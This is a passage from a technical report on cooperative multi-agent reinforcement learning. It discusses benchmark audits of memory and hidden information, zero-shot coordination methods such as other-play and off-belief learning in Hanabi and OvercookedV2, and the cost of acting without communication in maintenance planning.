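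I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ) / H(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where H is the entropy. This is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's action, given what it sees now, that its history removes. Suppose an agent at a junction turns left or right equally often when it has a certain view, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If its history lets us predict the turn with 90% accuracy either way, 0.47 bits remain and history use is 0.53.

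Private information flow from agent i to agent j is

I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ) / H(aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ)

Even when we know everything agent j has seen and done, we may still be uncertain about its action. This measure is the share of that uncertainty that agent i's history and observation remove. Tessera and colleagues relate it to meaningful partial observability.

Two further measures describe coordination. Same-step coupling measures how strongly two agents' simultaneous actions are related beyond what their current observations explain. Influence over time measures how much one agent's past helps predict another agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts.

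Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even when the variables are unrelated. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if its original value was higher than the average for the shuffled data. The table shows how many scenarios had each property. For memory, they required both a significant improvement in returns and some use of history. All 37 scenarios showed some use of history, so the result for memory depended only on returns.

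| Suite | Task | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments (MPE) | Particles move to landmarks or guide each other | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | Battles modelled on SMAC | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | Battles modelled on SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
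| MaBrax | Agents control different parts of one robot | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | The card game with two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | Cooks work together and see the whole kitchen | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cooks work together with some information hidden | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

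MPE is the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria, but two of its three scenarios allow messages. In Speaker-Listener, one agent sees the goal but cannot move, while the other can move but has to learn the goal through a narrow message channel. In Simple Reference, each agent sees the other's goal, and the two share a wider channel. Agents coordinate without messages only in Simple Spread, where each must cover a different landmark. Memory also improved returns least in Simple Spread, by 2.5 compared with 6.5 in Simple Reference and 14.8 in Speaker-Listener, though returns in different tasks are not strictly comparable.

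### What a missing benefit from memory means

An agent with memory can always ignore it, so the best policy with memory is never worse than the best reactive one. In the audit, however, policies with memory often did worse. Among the 21 scenarios where memory had no significant benefit, the median difference was negative in 14, zero in two and positive in five. A negative difference must come from training, probably because recurrent networks are harder to train, and does not show that a better-trained memory would be useless. The first column of results is therefore not a reliable list of which tasks require memory.

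Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures describe the behaviour these algorithms learned, and that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results for the same scenario.

In Hanabi, the clearest example, players depend on hints, yet memory raised the score by only 0.28 points out of 25, which was not significant. The researchers attribute this to independent PPO and MAPPO making poor use of recurrent networks in this game. The format of the observations may also matter. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) also found no advantage from memory in Hanabi, but noted that the agents could see the entire discard pile. Players who could see only its top card would have more to remember.

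The need for memory is also a poor proxy for hidden information in general. The two-coin game lasts one step, so memory is useless in it, although each player would benefit greatly from seeing the other's coin. Conversely, an agent may need memory only to keep track of obstacles it has passed, which has nothing to do with its teammates.

The positive results support firmer conclusions. When agents with memory reliably get more reward than agents without it, their policies are doing something useful that the memoryless policies did not learn. This could still be very simple, such as counting steps.

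### A measure that should always be zero

Private information flow has a more basic problem. Under decentralised execution, agent j chooses its action from its own history and observation, and possibly its own random numbers. Once we know that history and observation, nothing agent i has seen can improve our prediction of j's action. The measure's exact value is therefore zero for every decentralised team on any task, unless something outside the recorded history, such as an action mask, affects the action.

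The value is zero even when the hidden information is essential. In the two-coin game, B names a side after seeing only B's own coin, so once B's coin is known, A's coin gives no further information about B's answer. If A can send a message, the message becomes part of B's observation, and the value is still zero. This is because the measure tests whether an agent's behaviour depends on information the agent does not have, and such dependence is impossible.

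History use should likewise be zero for any policy without memory, because its action probabilities depend only on the current observation. The estimates for these policies are far from zero. In the MaBrax task with a four-legged robot, independent PPO scored 0.46 for history use without memory and 0.02 with it. Memoryless policies also scored between 0.10 and 0.17 on the five layouts of Overcooked V1.

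A likely reason is that the formula requires the current observation to be held fixed, and the estimator cannot do this. It compares recorded steps that are close to one another, but few steps are close when an observation consists of many numbers. An earlier observation, or a teammate's, then seems to add information about the action because it resembles the agent's current observation. This error comes from the link between an agent's action and its own observation. Shuffling the actions also breaks that link, so it does not correct for the error.

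The rule for counting a property as present is also lenient. Tessera and colleagues counted a property as present if the highest value across all agents and training methods exceeded the average for the shuffled data. An estimate that was pure noise would exceed that average about half the time, and with four independent training methods, at least one would exceed it about 15 times out of 16. They chose this rule so that they would report a property as absent only if no method produced it, which makes their negative findings more reliable than their positive ones.

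Tessera and colleagues offer some support for the measure. They found private information flow in 9 of the 11 layouts in Overcooked V2, which was designed to hide information between teammates, compared with 1 of 5 in Overcooked V1, where everyone sees everything. The estimates may respond to differences in what the agents see, even if they do not measure what the formula defines. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because the Overcooked V1 layouts had only two chances to exceed the baseline instead of four. The researchers left MAPPO out of those layouts because a centralised critic adds nothing when agents see everything.

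For these reasons, the figure of 26 out of 37 scenarios is weak evidence that agents need their teammates' private information. A more informative test would be to give agents that information and see whether they earn more reward, as Ellis and colleagues did when they varied p.

Influence over time does not have the same flaw, because it leaves out the agent's current observation. A teammate's last move can affect what the agent sees now, and so what it does next. However, the measure also counts very simple reactions, so an agent that steps aside whenever a teammate appears in front of it would score above zero without inferring anything about the teammate's goal.

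### Do the two StarCraft findings conflict?

The audit appears at first to contradict the earlier study. Ellis and colleagues found that blind policies could win many SMAC battles, while Tessera and colleagues found that memory helped on all nine of the original maps they tested. Both studies included 2s3z and 3s5z, where blind MAPPO policies matched sighted ones in the first study and memory significantly improved returns in the second.

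The studies used different simulators. SMAC runs on StarCraft II itself. *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced SMAX, which it calls a "novel SMAC-like JAX environment" (JAX is a software library for fast numerical computing). SMAX borrows SMAC's scenarios but does not run StarCraft II, so a result on one may not hold on the other.

The studies also asked different questions. Ellis and colleagues removed the agents' observations except for the current time step, while Tessera and colleagues tested agents that had observations but no memory. Both findings could hold for the same battle. An agent that replays a list of actions has to know which step it is on. A recurrent network can count steps, but a reactive network can't tell which step it is on unless its observation includes the time. Memory could therefore help in a fully predictable battle even if the agents don't use it to infer anything hidden.

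Tessera and colleagues also suggest that SMACv2's redesign may not have increased the flow of private information as intended, because they found such a flow in two-thirds of the old maps and two-thirds of the new ones. Their evidence comes from three new maps, a different simulator and a measure that should be zero. Their audit covers the standard SMACv2 maps, which Ellis and colleagues considered a test of variety more than of hidden information. It does not cover the extended challenge, which Ellis and colleagues designed to make hidden information matter.

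### Harder battles without more hidden information

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes StarCraft harder in another way, with 12 scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military tactics. The maps are about 80 by 80 cells, compared with 32 by 32 in SMAC, and units have more abilities. A team can often win by destroying a key building or surviving for a set time instead of killing every enemy.

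In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", for example, 14 enemy units attack the team's base while its seven fighters are too far away to defend it. If the fighters approach the enemy's headquarters, the enemy units turn back to protect it. The faster units arrive first, so the fighters can defeat the enemy a few units at a time.

Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning algorithms and found that nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario never produced a win. Only three of their 432 trials with large language models succeeded. The four models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. These trials allowed communication, since a main agent coordinated the others.

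Agents can win without using the intended tactic. One algorithm won 93% of its battles in one scenario, but replays showed that it had not followed that tactic. Hong and colleagues therefore added measures such as how often units approach the main target and how many survive. These describe the agents' behaviour in more detail but do not measure whether an agent has inferred anything it cannot see.

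The low win rates do not show that agents must reason about what they cannot see, either. HLSMAC keeps SMAC's observation format and is hard because it requires long sequences of actions and unfamiliar abilities. In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", the enemies' retreat follows a script, and the winning plan is always to march on the headquarters. The best algorithm won 97% of these battles. A policy that ignores its observations might do well too, but none was among the 21 algorithms tested.

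## Can agents that coordinate silently work with unfamiliar partners?

Agents that win while ignoring most of what they observe usually learn to coordinate by training together. When several agents learn at once, each agent's early behaviour changes which actions bring the others the most reward. Suppose agents heading left through the POGEMA corridor happen to back out slightly more often than agents heading right. Agents heading right then get more reward by pressing on, which makes backing out the better choice for agents heading left, and the habit strengthens until every agent follows it. A second training run could just as easily settle on the opposite habit. An agent from one run would then do as badly with an agent from the other as two coin players who follow opposite rules.

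A benchmark that tests agents only with their training partners cannot show whether they are inferring what a partner needs or following a convention learned in training. An agent that gives way may have worked out from its partner's movements that the partner needs to get through, or it may give way to anything that approaches from the left. Its moves and score are the same in both cases. Recorded games do not reveal the difference either. Tessera and colleagues point out that their measure of same-step coupling cannot distinguish roles that the task calls for from arbitrary conventions. The difference shows only when a partner does something that the convention does not cover.

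### The Prediction Game

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues built a game that seems impossible to win without inferring what the other agents will do. At each step, each of four agents picks an action and predicts the actions of the other three. The shared reward rises with the number of correct predictions. Each agent observes only the previous actions of its two immediate neighbours.

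The agents learned with independent PPO, each with its own network, in ten training runs. Some were "blind" in a stricter sense than the StarCraft policies described earlier, because they received no input, not even the time step or their own past actions.

| | Memory | No memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with training partners | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
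| Two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Blind agents did nearly as well as the others because agents can coordinate by being predictable. If every agent settles on a fixed pattern of actions, each can learn the others' patterns from the reward alone, without observations. The agents that had observations did much the same, and their actions depended only weakly on what they saw or remembered.

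For the second row, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow a fixed rule. Each partner repeats one action for a set number of steps, then moves on to the next, starting each episode at a random point in the sequence. With four actions and three repeats, it might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. An observer with memory could learn this pattern quickly, yet the agents with memory scored 4.80, only slightly more than the 4.57 of blind agents with the same kind of network, and the confidence intervals overlap. This comparison is more informative than the size of the drop, because if the fixed partners' own predictions count towards the shared reward, part of the drop would have happened however well the learners predicted.

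Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch beside two such partners. This time, agents with memory learned to identify the cycles and predict the next action. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed to predict the fixed partners. The learners' actions also depended much more on their observations and memory than before.

The networks and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so neither explains why the first teams inferred so little. The original task rewarded agreement as well as it rewarded inference, and agreement was easier to learn. Tessera and colleagues conclude that when a benchmark allows such shortcuts, researchers should re-examine the benchmark rather than the algorithm. That seems right for this game. But the agents trained with partners that repeat themselves learned to read those partners, and the experiment does not test whether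 they could read any other kind.

### Pairing agents that have never met

In 2019, Bard and colleagues found that the learning agents of the time failed to collaborate at all with unknown teammates in Hanabi. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, defined a test for this problem. Developers may agree on a learning algorithm but must train their agents separately, and the agents then play together without any practice. Agents receive a cross-play score for games with these unfamiliar partners and a self-play score for games with their own training partners. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents depend on something that only their training partners share.

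In a game with ten levers, two players each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together, in self-play, settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so two separately trained agents choose the same one with probability 1/9 and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but an algorithm that maximises the self-play score would never choose it.

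Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, object that the test requires every party to know the exact task, to know that the others know it, and so on, which rarely holds outside a simulator. For example, two robot makers would probably model the same warehouse slightly differently.

### Other-play: training against relabelled partners

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds the tenth lever by preventing agents from agreeing on labels. It starts from the symmetries of a task, which are the ways of renaming its states, observations and actions that leave the task unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Ordinary training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward of two policies played together. Other-play instead maximises

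the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. If π₁ and π₂ both choose lever 3, the relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine equal levers, and the average falls to 0.11. Choosing the tenth lever still earns 0.9 because no relabelling moves it.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. In each training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random permutation, so "a blue hint means play your first card" cannot become a convention. Hu and colleagues added this method, other-play, to SAD, then the best learning method for the game, and trained twelve agents per version, with different seeds and network designs. Plain SAD scored 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An auxiliary task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable,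 raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 in every version.

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So even an agent that plays well with others trained the same way may be a poor partner for a person.

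Other-play has two known weaknesses. Someone has to list the symmetries beforehand, and the method can't rule out arbitrary conventions that break no symmetry. For example, a team can agree that any colour hint means "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are permuted. Hu and colleagues found an agent that had learned exactly this convention. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved more generally that several incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score, and that other-play has no consistent way to choose among them. Adding a tie-breaking rule makes the method optimal for the problem as they formalise it. They see this as a defect of the formal problem, since zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude arbitrary tie-breaking.

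### Off-belief learning: taking moves at face value

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, restrict what an agent may read into its partner's moves. When a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, the card is certainly green. If the players have agreed to mention colours only for playable cards, it is also playable, but that second conclusion depends on the agreement. Off-belief learning removes it by having each agent interpret the past as if everybody had been following a fixed baseline policy π₀. The agent assumes that from now on everybody will follow the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of a situation in which agent i has history hᵢ is then

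V(hᵢ) = Σ Pr(h | hᵢ, π₀) V^π₁(h)

where the sum runs over all complete histories h of the game that fit what agent i has seen. If π₀ chooses at random, a hint still shows that the card is green but gives no clue about why the partner mentioned it.

In a small test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Ordinary training produces pairs that use the light as a code and always score 10. About half of these pairs use the light for "dog" and the rest for "cat", so when Alice and Bob come from different pairs, they score 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't.

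Under off-belief learning with a random baseline, Bob treats the light as meaningless. A guess would be worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. For Alice, using the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Every training run learns to remove the barrier, and every pair scores 5. Off-belief learning assumes random play only when interpreting past moves. An agent that also expected its partner to act randomly in the future would end the game for 1 point, because it could not count on Bob to use what he saw.

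Researchers can repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new baseline. A second-level agent assumes that its partner gives useful hints, as a first-level agent would, and can draw conclusions from those hints. In Hanabi, first-level agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so agents can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. Fourth-level agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. With a bot trained to imitate human players, they scored 16.76, compared with 8.55 for other-play.

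The guarantee that all runs reach the same policy holds only when agents take turns, but POGEMA's agents all move at once. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as a sequence in which no agent sees the earlier moves until the step is over. But the resulting policy can depend on the order of the sequence, so separate developers would have to agree on the order.

### Where Hanabi stands in 2025 and 2026

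In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with ordinary independent PPO and changed mainly the entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. After training, each agent always took its most likely action. In two-player teams, raising the bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the self-play score, from 24.51 to 24.48, but raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, above the previous record of 24.30. With three players, cross-play rose even more, from 3.57 to 24.28.

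A one-step game from the same paper shows why randomness helps. Two agents choose among three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Against a partner that picks all three about equally often, the first two actions each earn an average of (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3, and the third earns 1. A strong entropy bonus keeps both agents choosing roughly this randomly, so they come to favour the third action in every training run. With a weak bonus, chance early in training leads the pair to settle on the first or second action, and agents from separate runs end up incompatible.

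Forkel and colleagues prove that in any Dec-POMDP a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from every starting point, under idealised training with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every choice. However, that policy may be poor. If showing Bob the pet carries a penalty of 8 instead of 5 or less, Alice has to be nearly sure that Bob will use what he sees. A bonus strong enough to prevent codes also makes Bob too unreliable, so she ends the game instead. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, a bonus that closes the gap also leaves the agents unable to play well.

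A cross-play score of 24.45 in Hanabi comes from pairing copies of one program trained from different random seeds, so it doesn't show that coordination with strangers is solved in that game. Differences in the code may matter little. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 variants of an other-play program in Yokai and found an average score of 4.89 when partners came from the same variant and 4.85 when they came from different ones. The study tested only that method and game, and all its agents learned by the same principle.

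Partners that learned by a different principle are much harder to work with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) paired Hanabi agents with two kinds of outside partner: bots trained on records of human games, and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the written conventions of a community of human players. Will-Hanabi scores 21.05 when paired with itself. The table gives two-player scores.

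| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
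| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The high-entropy agents have the best cross-play score in the table but do worse than any other agent when paired with the bots trained on human games. They have all learned the same way of playing, which differs from how people play. A high cross-play score is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for working with strangers in general.

The lower rows come from a different approach, in which Chirra and colleagues gave a large language model the rules of the game, a simulator for testing its ideas, and two hours to write a policy as a computer program. The program then plays without the language model, using only its own observations and memory. The hybrid is a neural network trained by high-entropy independent PPO, with an extra reward for matching the moves of such a program. It scores higher when paired with Will-Hanabi than copies of Will-Hanabi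 score together.

### What OvercookedV2 changed

Agents sometimes score poorly with strangers for reasons other than clashing conventions. Researchers had long tested coordination with new partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering dishes. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that many failures occurred simply because the agent got stuck in situations it had never seen, such as when a new partner put a plate on an unusual counter.

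A variant of the pet game illustrates this. Alice presses any one of several buttons, and each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always tell which animal it is, whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on a button beforehand. Agents trained together still failed with strangers, because Bob had only learned about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

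Gessler and colleagues tested this idea in Overcooked by letting separately trained agents play together, saving every tenth situation, and using the saved situations as starting points for further training. The agents still practised only with their own partners. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140, and the gap to self-play fell from 104 points to 44. In Forced Coordination, the gap fell from 61 to 8. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures were largely due to unfamiliar situations and that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is less clear in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where the gap fell only from 118 points to 71.

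OvercookedV2 makes coordination itself the difficulty. Agents see only part of the kitchen, their starting positions can vary, and a sign that only nearby agents can see shows which recipe to cook. There are three types of new kitchen:

- In "grounded coordination", one agent sees the recipe and the other has to cook it. The first can press a button that reveals the recipe for a price, much like Alice's barrier.
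- In "test-time protocol formation", there is no such button, but the agents learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to work out a code during the game.
- In "demo cook", there is neither a button nor feedback, and an agent shows its partner the recipe by starting to cook it.

The table gives average scores, which can fall below zero because agents lose points for mistakes. The last column comes from Chirra and colleagues.

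| Kitchen | Ordinary training, self-play | Ordinary training, cross-play | Extra starting situations, cross-play | Other-play, cross-play | Code by GPT-6 Astra, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 150 |
| Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 155 |
| Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 177 |
| Demo, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 191 |
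| Demo, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 211 |

In the new kitchens, extra starting situations no longer come close to closing the gap, so these kitchens do test something else. Gessler and colleagues watched the games and saw agents rely on private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, the agents stood still or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish. No fixed policy can succeed with every partner in the protocol kitchens, and Gessler and colleagues expected that agents would need new algorithms that adapt during play.

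By November 2026, programs written by general-purpose language models had outperformed every earlier method in all six kitchens. Some of these programs signal a code, detect when the partner does not follow it, and switch to another code. They send no messages and see only their own part of the kitchen, so agents can coordinate silently with partners they have never met.

Two programs written by the same model draw on the same knowledge of kitchens and games, so these partners are not complete strangers. Programs by different models also worked well together, but those models were presumably trained on many of the same texts. Memory of the benchmark itself is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the models' programs also did well in two new ones. People who cook with a stranger also rely on shared background, so this may be a fair version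 of the test, though it differs from training two networks from scratch.

### When a convention is good enough

None of this matters much to someone who owns all the robots. A warehouse operator can install the same network on every machine, as the learned methods in the POGEMA comparison do, and the convention "agents heading right go first" will then work every time. Replacing that convention with inference would make the robots slower to act and sometimes wrong. Being predictable is also a good solution in the Prediction Game if the four agents will always work together. Hu and colleagues instead motivated zero-shot coordination with the case of cars from several manufacturers that meet in traffic.

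Preparing agents for unfamiliar partners can also lower their score with familiar ones. The robust choice earns 0.9 instead of 1 with the levers and 5 instead of 10 in the pet game. In the simple grounded kitchen of OvercookedV2, other-play lowered the self-play score from 154 to 122. The loss can be very small, however, and high-entropy agents in two-player Hanabi gave up only 0.03 points. An owner whose robots never meet outsiders has no reason to accept any loss and need not treat a low cross-play score as a fault.

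Even a fleet with one owner may have to work with unfamiliar partners. If the operator retrains the network and updates only half the robots, the two halves may be as incompatible as agents from separate training runs. A person walking through the aisles never took part in the training, and a robot with a failed sensor may behave more like the fixed partners in the Prediction Game than like a teammate. An operator who expects any of these situations should test for them.

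Conventions can also spread without joint training. Human Hanabi players write theirs down, and newcomers learn them before their first game. A written description alone also made GPT-6 Astra's programs much better partners for Will-Hanabi. Several robot owners could likewise publish a rule for who goes first in a corridor, as road authorities do for junctions, so that their robots would not have to infer it. In situations the rule did not cover, a robot would still have to rely on reading its partner's movements.

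## How much performance is lost without messages or a central plan?

A team that has to read its partners' movements can never do better, at its best, than a team that can also talk. For any one task, the best possible scores come in a fixed order:

V_silent ≤ V_messages ≤ V_central

V_silent is the highest average reward a team can earn without explicit communication. V_messages is the highest average reward when every agent can send the others everything it observes without reducing the reward. V_central is the highest average reward for a central planner that sees the global state. V_messages is at least as high as V_silent because agents can ignore the messages they receive. V_central is at least as high as V_messages because a central planner can simulate what the agents would have observed and sent, and then order the same moves.

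The two-rescuer example from the start of this report shows how far apart these values can be. The rescuers' signals point to the victim's door with probability 0.8, and they lose points if they enter different doors.

| Penalty for splitting up | Silent team | Team that shares its signals | Planner that sees the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.36 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The value of communication is V_messages − V_silent. It rises from 0.64 to 6 when the penalty for splitting up rises from 2 points to 20, although the sensors and messages stay the same, because a failure to coordinate loses more points. Messages cannot close the gap between 6 and 10, since neither rescuer knows for certain where the victim is.

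### When messages cost something

Pynadath and Tambe, and Goldman and Zilberstein, also study teams that lose some of their reward for each message they send. The best achievable score then lies between V_silent and V_messages. It falls as this penalty grows, but never below V_silent, because the agents can always send nothing.

Suppose each message deducts c points from the rescuers' score. One message is enough, because if A reports its signal and both follow it, they average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 before the deduction, the same as when they share both signals. If A always sends a message, they average 6 − c. If they agree that A sends a message only when its signal is "right", B can take silence to mean "left". A then sends a message half the time, and they average 6 − c/2. With the penalty of 20, this beats the best plan without messages as long as c is below 12. With the penalty of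 2, c must be below 1.28.

This trick also explains why planning becomes hard again when sending a message carries a penalty, as Pynadath and Tambe proved. The agents then have to decide when a message is worth sending, and what B should conclude from A's silence depends on A's rule for sending messages.

### Why a measured gap is not the price of silence

Experiments measure trained teams, which may fall short of the best possible ones. The distance between a silent team's score and the central optimum has two parts:

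V_central − score = (V_central − V_silent) + (V_silent − score)

The first part is the loss actually caused by acting separately on local observations. The second comes from imperfect learning, and better training could remove it. A single score gives only the total, which can overstate the first part but never understate it, provided that V_central is known exactly.

In the Hallway experiment by Wojtala and colleagues, communicating agents had a win rate 86 percentage points higher than ordinary silent QMIX agents, but better training of the silent agents closed about 70 of those points. The original gap therefore greatly overstated the loss from having no messages.

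A comparison between two trained teams, one with messages and one without, is harder to interpret because each may perform below the best possible for its setting by an unknown amount. The difference between their scores can therefore be larger or smaller than the value of communication.

### The price of decentralisation in maintenance planning

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, chose tasks small enough to compute a near-optimal central policy. They define the price of decentralisation as

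(C_dec − C*) / C* × 100%

where C_dec is the average cost under separately acting agents and C* is the cost under the best central policy.

Bhustali and colleagues used a system of four components, each of which is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Each component has its own agent, which can do nothing, repair it or inspect it. Inspections are noisy, and an agent that does not inspect learns nothing new about its component. Repairs, inspections, sending out a crew and the risk that the whole system fails all reduce the team's reward. The researchers varied how many components must work for the system to run, from all four to any one.

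The reference policy comes from SARSOP, a planning algorithm for single-agent problems with partial observability. This central controller has the inspection results of all four agents but does not see the true condition of the components. The agents could follow the same policy if they shared their results, so the reference corresponds to V_messages in the ordering above, and the study measures what agents lose by not sharing.

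In the six silent methods, each agent receives only its belief about its own component, which is the probability that the component is in each of the three conditions. This input does not include whether the other components work or the current time step. The table compares these methods with two others. DDQN is a single central learner that picks all four actions. In DCMAC, each agent picks its own action but receives the beliefs about all four components. The percentages are calculated from the costs that Bhustali and colleagues report for each method's best training run out of ten.

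| Components that must work | SARSOP's cost | DDQN's loss | DCMAC's loss | Average loss, six silent methods | Loss of the best silent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 747.5 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | None |
| Three | 303.9 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Two | 138.6 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Any one | 50.4 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 6.3% |

Bhustali and colleagues report an average loss of 0.3% when all four components must work and 10.3% when any one is enough. These averages include DCMAC, whose agents are not limited to local information. Excluding DCMAC raises the 10.3% average to 10.9%.

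DCMAC's agents have all the information the central policy has, so they could in principle match it, and their 6.8% loss must come from learning. The best method without communication, an actor-critic with a centralised critic, lost 6.3%. The lack of communication may therefore reduce performance very little in this study, with most of the measured loss coming from a failure to learn. When three components must work, even the central learner lost more than the methods without communication did on average.

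SARSOP's policy might not be optimal either. For the system that needs only one component, SARSOP's approximate lower bound on the cost is 43.7, well below the 50.4 that its policy achieved. If a much cheaper central policy exists, every loss in the last row is an underestimate.

The percentages also make the trend look steeper than it is, because the system becomes much cheaper to run as fewer components have to work. The average silent method lost about 2.0, 6.5, 8.1 and 5.5 cost units, from the first row to the last, so the loss was largest when two components had to work. But the silent methods always beat the best fixed inspection and repair rule, which cost 39% more than SARSOP's policy in the last row.

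### Why spare components make coordination harder

When all four components must work, an agent whose component has failed should repair it whatever the others are doing. When one working component is enough, the right choice depends on the other components, because a repair is needed only if all of them have failed.

A one-step version shows the problem for learning. Two components have both failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 300. If either component is enough, the team should repair only the cheaper one and pay 30. But suppose each agent does not yet know what its partner will do and treats both options as equally likely. For the first agent, doing nothing costs (300 + 30)/2 = 165 on average and repairing costs (50 + 80)/2 = 65. For the second, the averages are 175 and 55. Both agents learn to repair, and the team pays 80. If both components were needed, the same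 reasoning would correctly lead both agents to repair.

VDN, which adds up one value per agent, makes this mistake, and Bhustali and colleagues argue that QMIX has the same weakness. In the full task with one component needed, VDN lost 15.4% and QMIX lost 12.5%. Bhustali and colleagues leave open why actor-critic methods also do worse as redundancy increases.

The one-step game has no hidden information, and two agents that can't communicate could agree beforehand that only the second will ever repair. Hidden information matters more in the full task, where a repair can fail and one agent cannot tell whether another's component is still sound. Redundancy therefore both raises the value of information and makes learning harder.

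The best team without communication avoided this problem by repairing on a fixed schedule. Agent 1 repaired its component every five steps from step 7, and agent 2 did the same from step 4, so their repairs were staggered. Agents 3 and 4, whose components are more expensive to repair, never acted, and no agent made any inspections. Without inspections, an agent's belief follows the same path after every repair, so the agent can use it to track the time since its last repair. This is effectively an open-loop policy, and it came within 6.3% of a controller that used inspection results from the whole system.

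### What POGEMA's comparison of twelve methods shows

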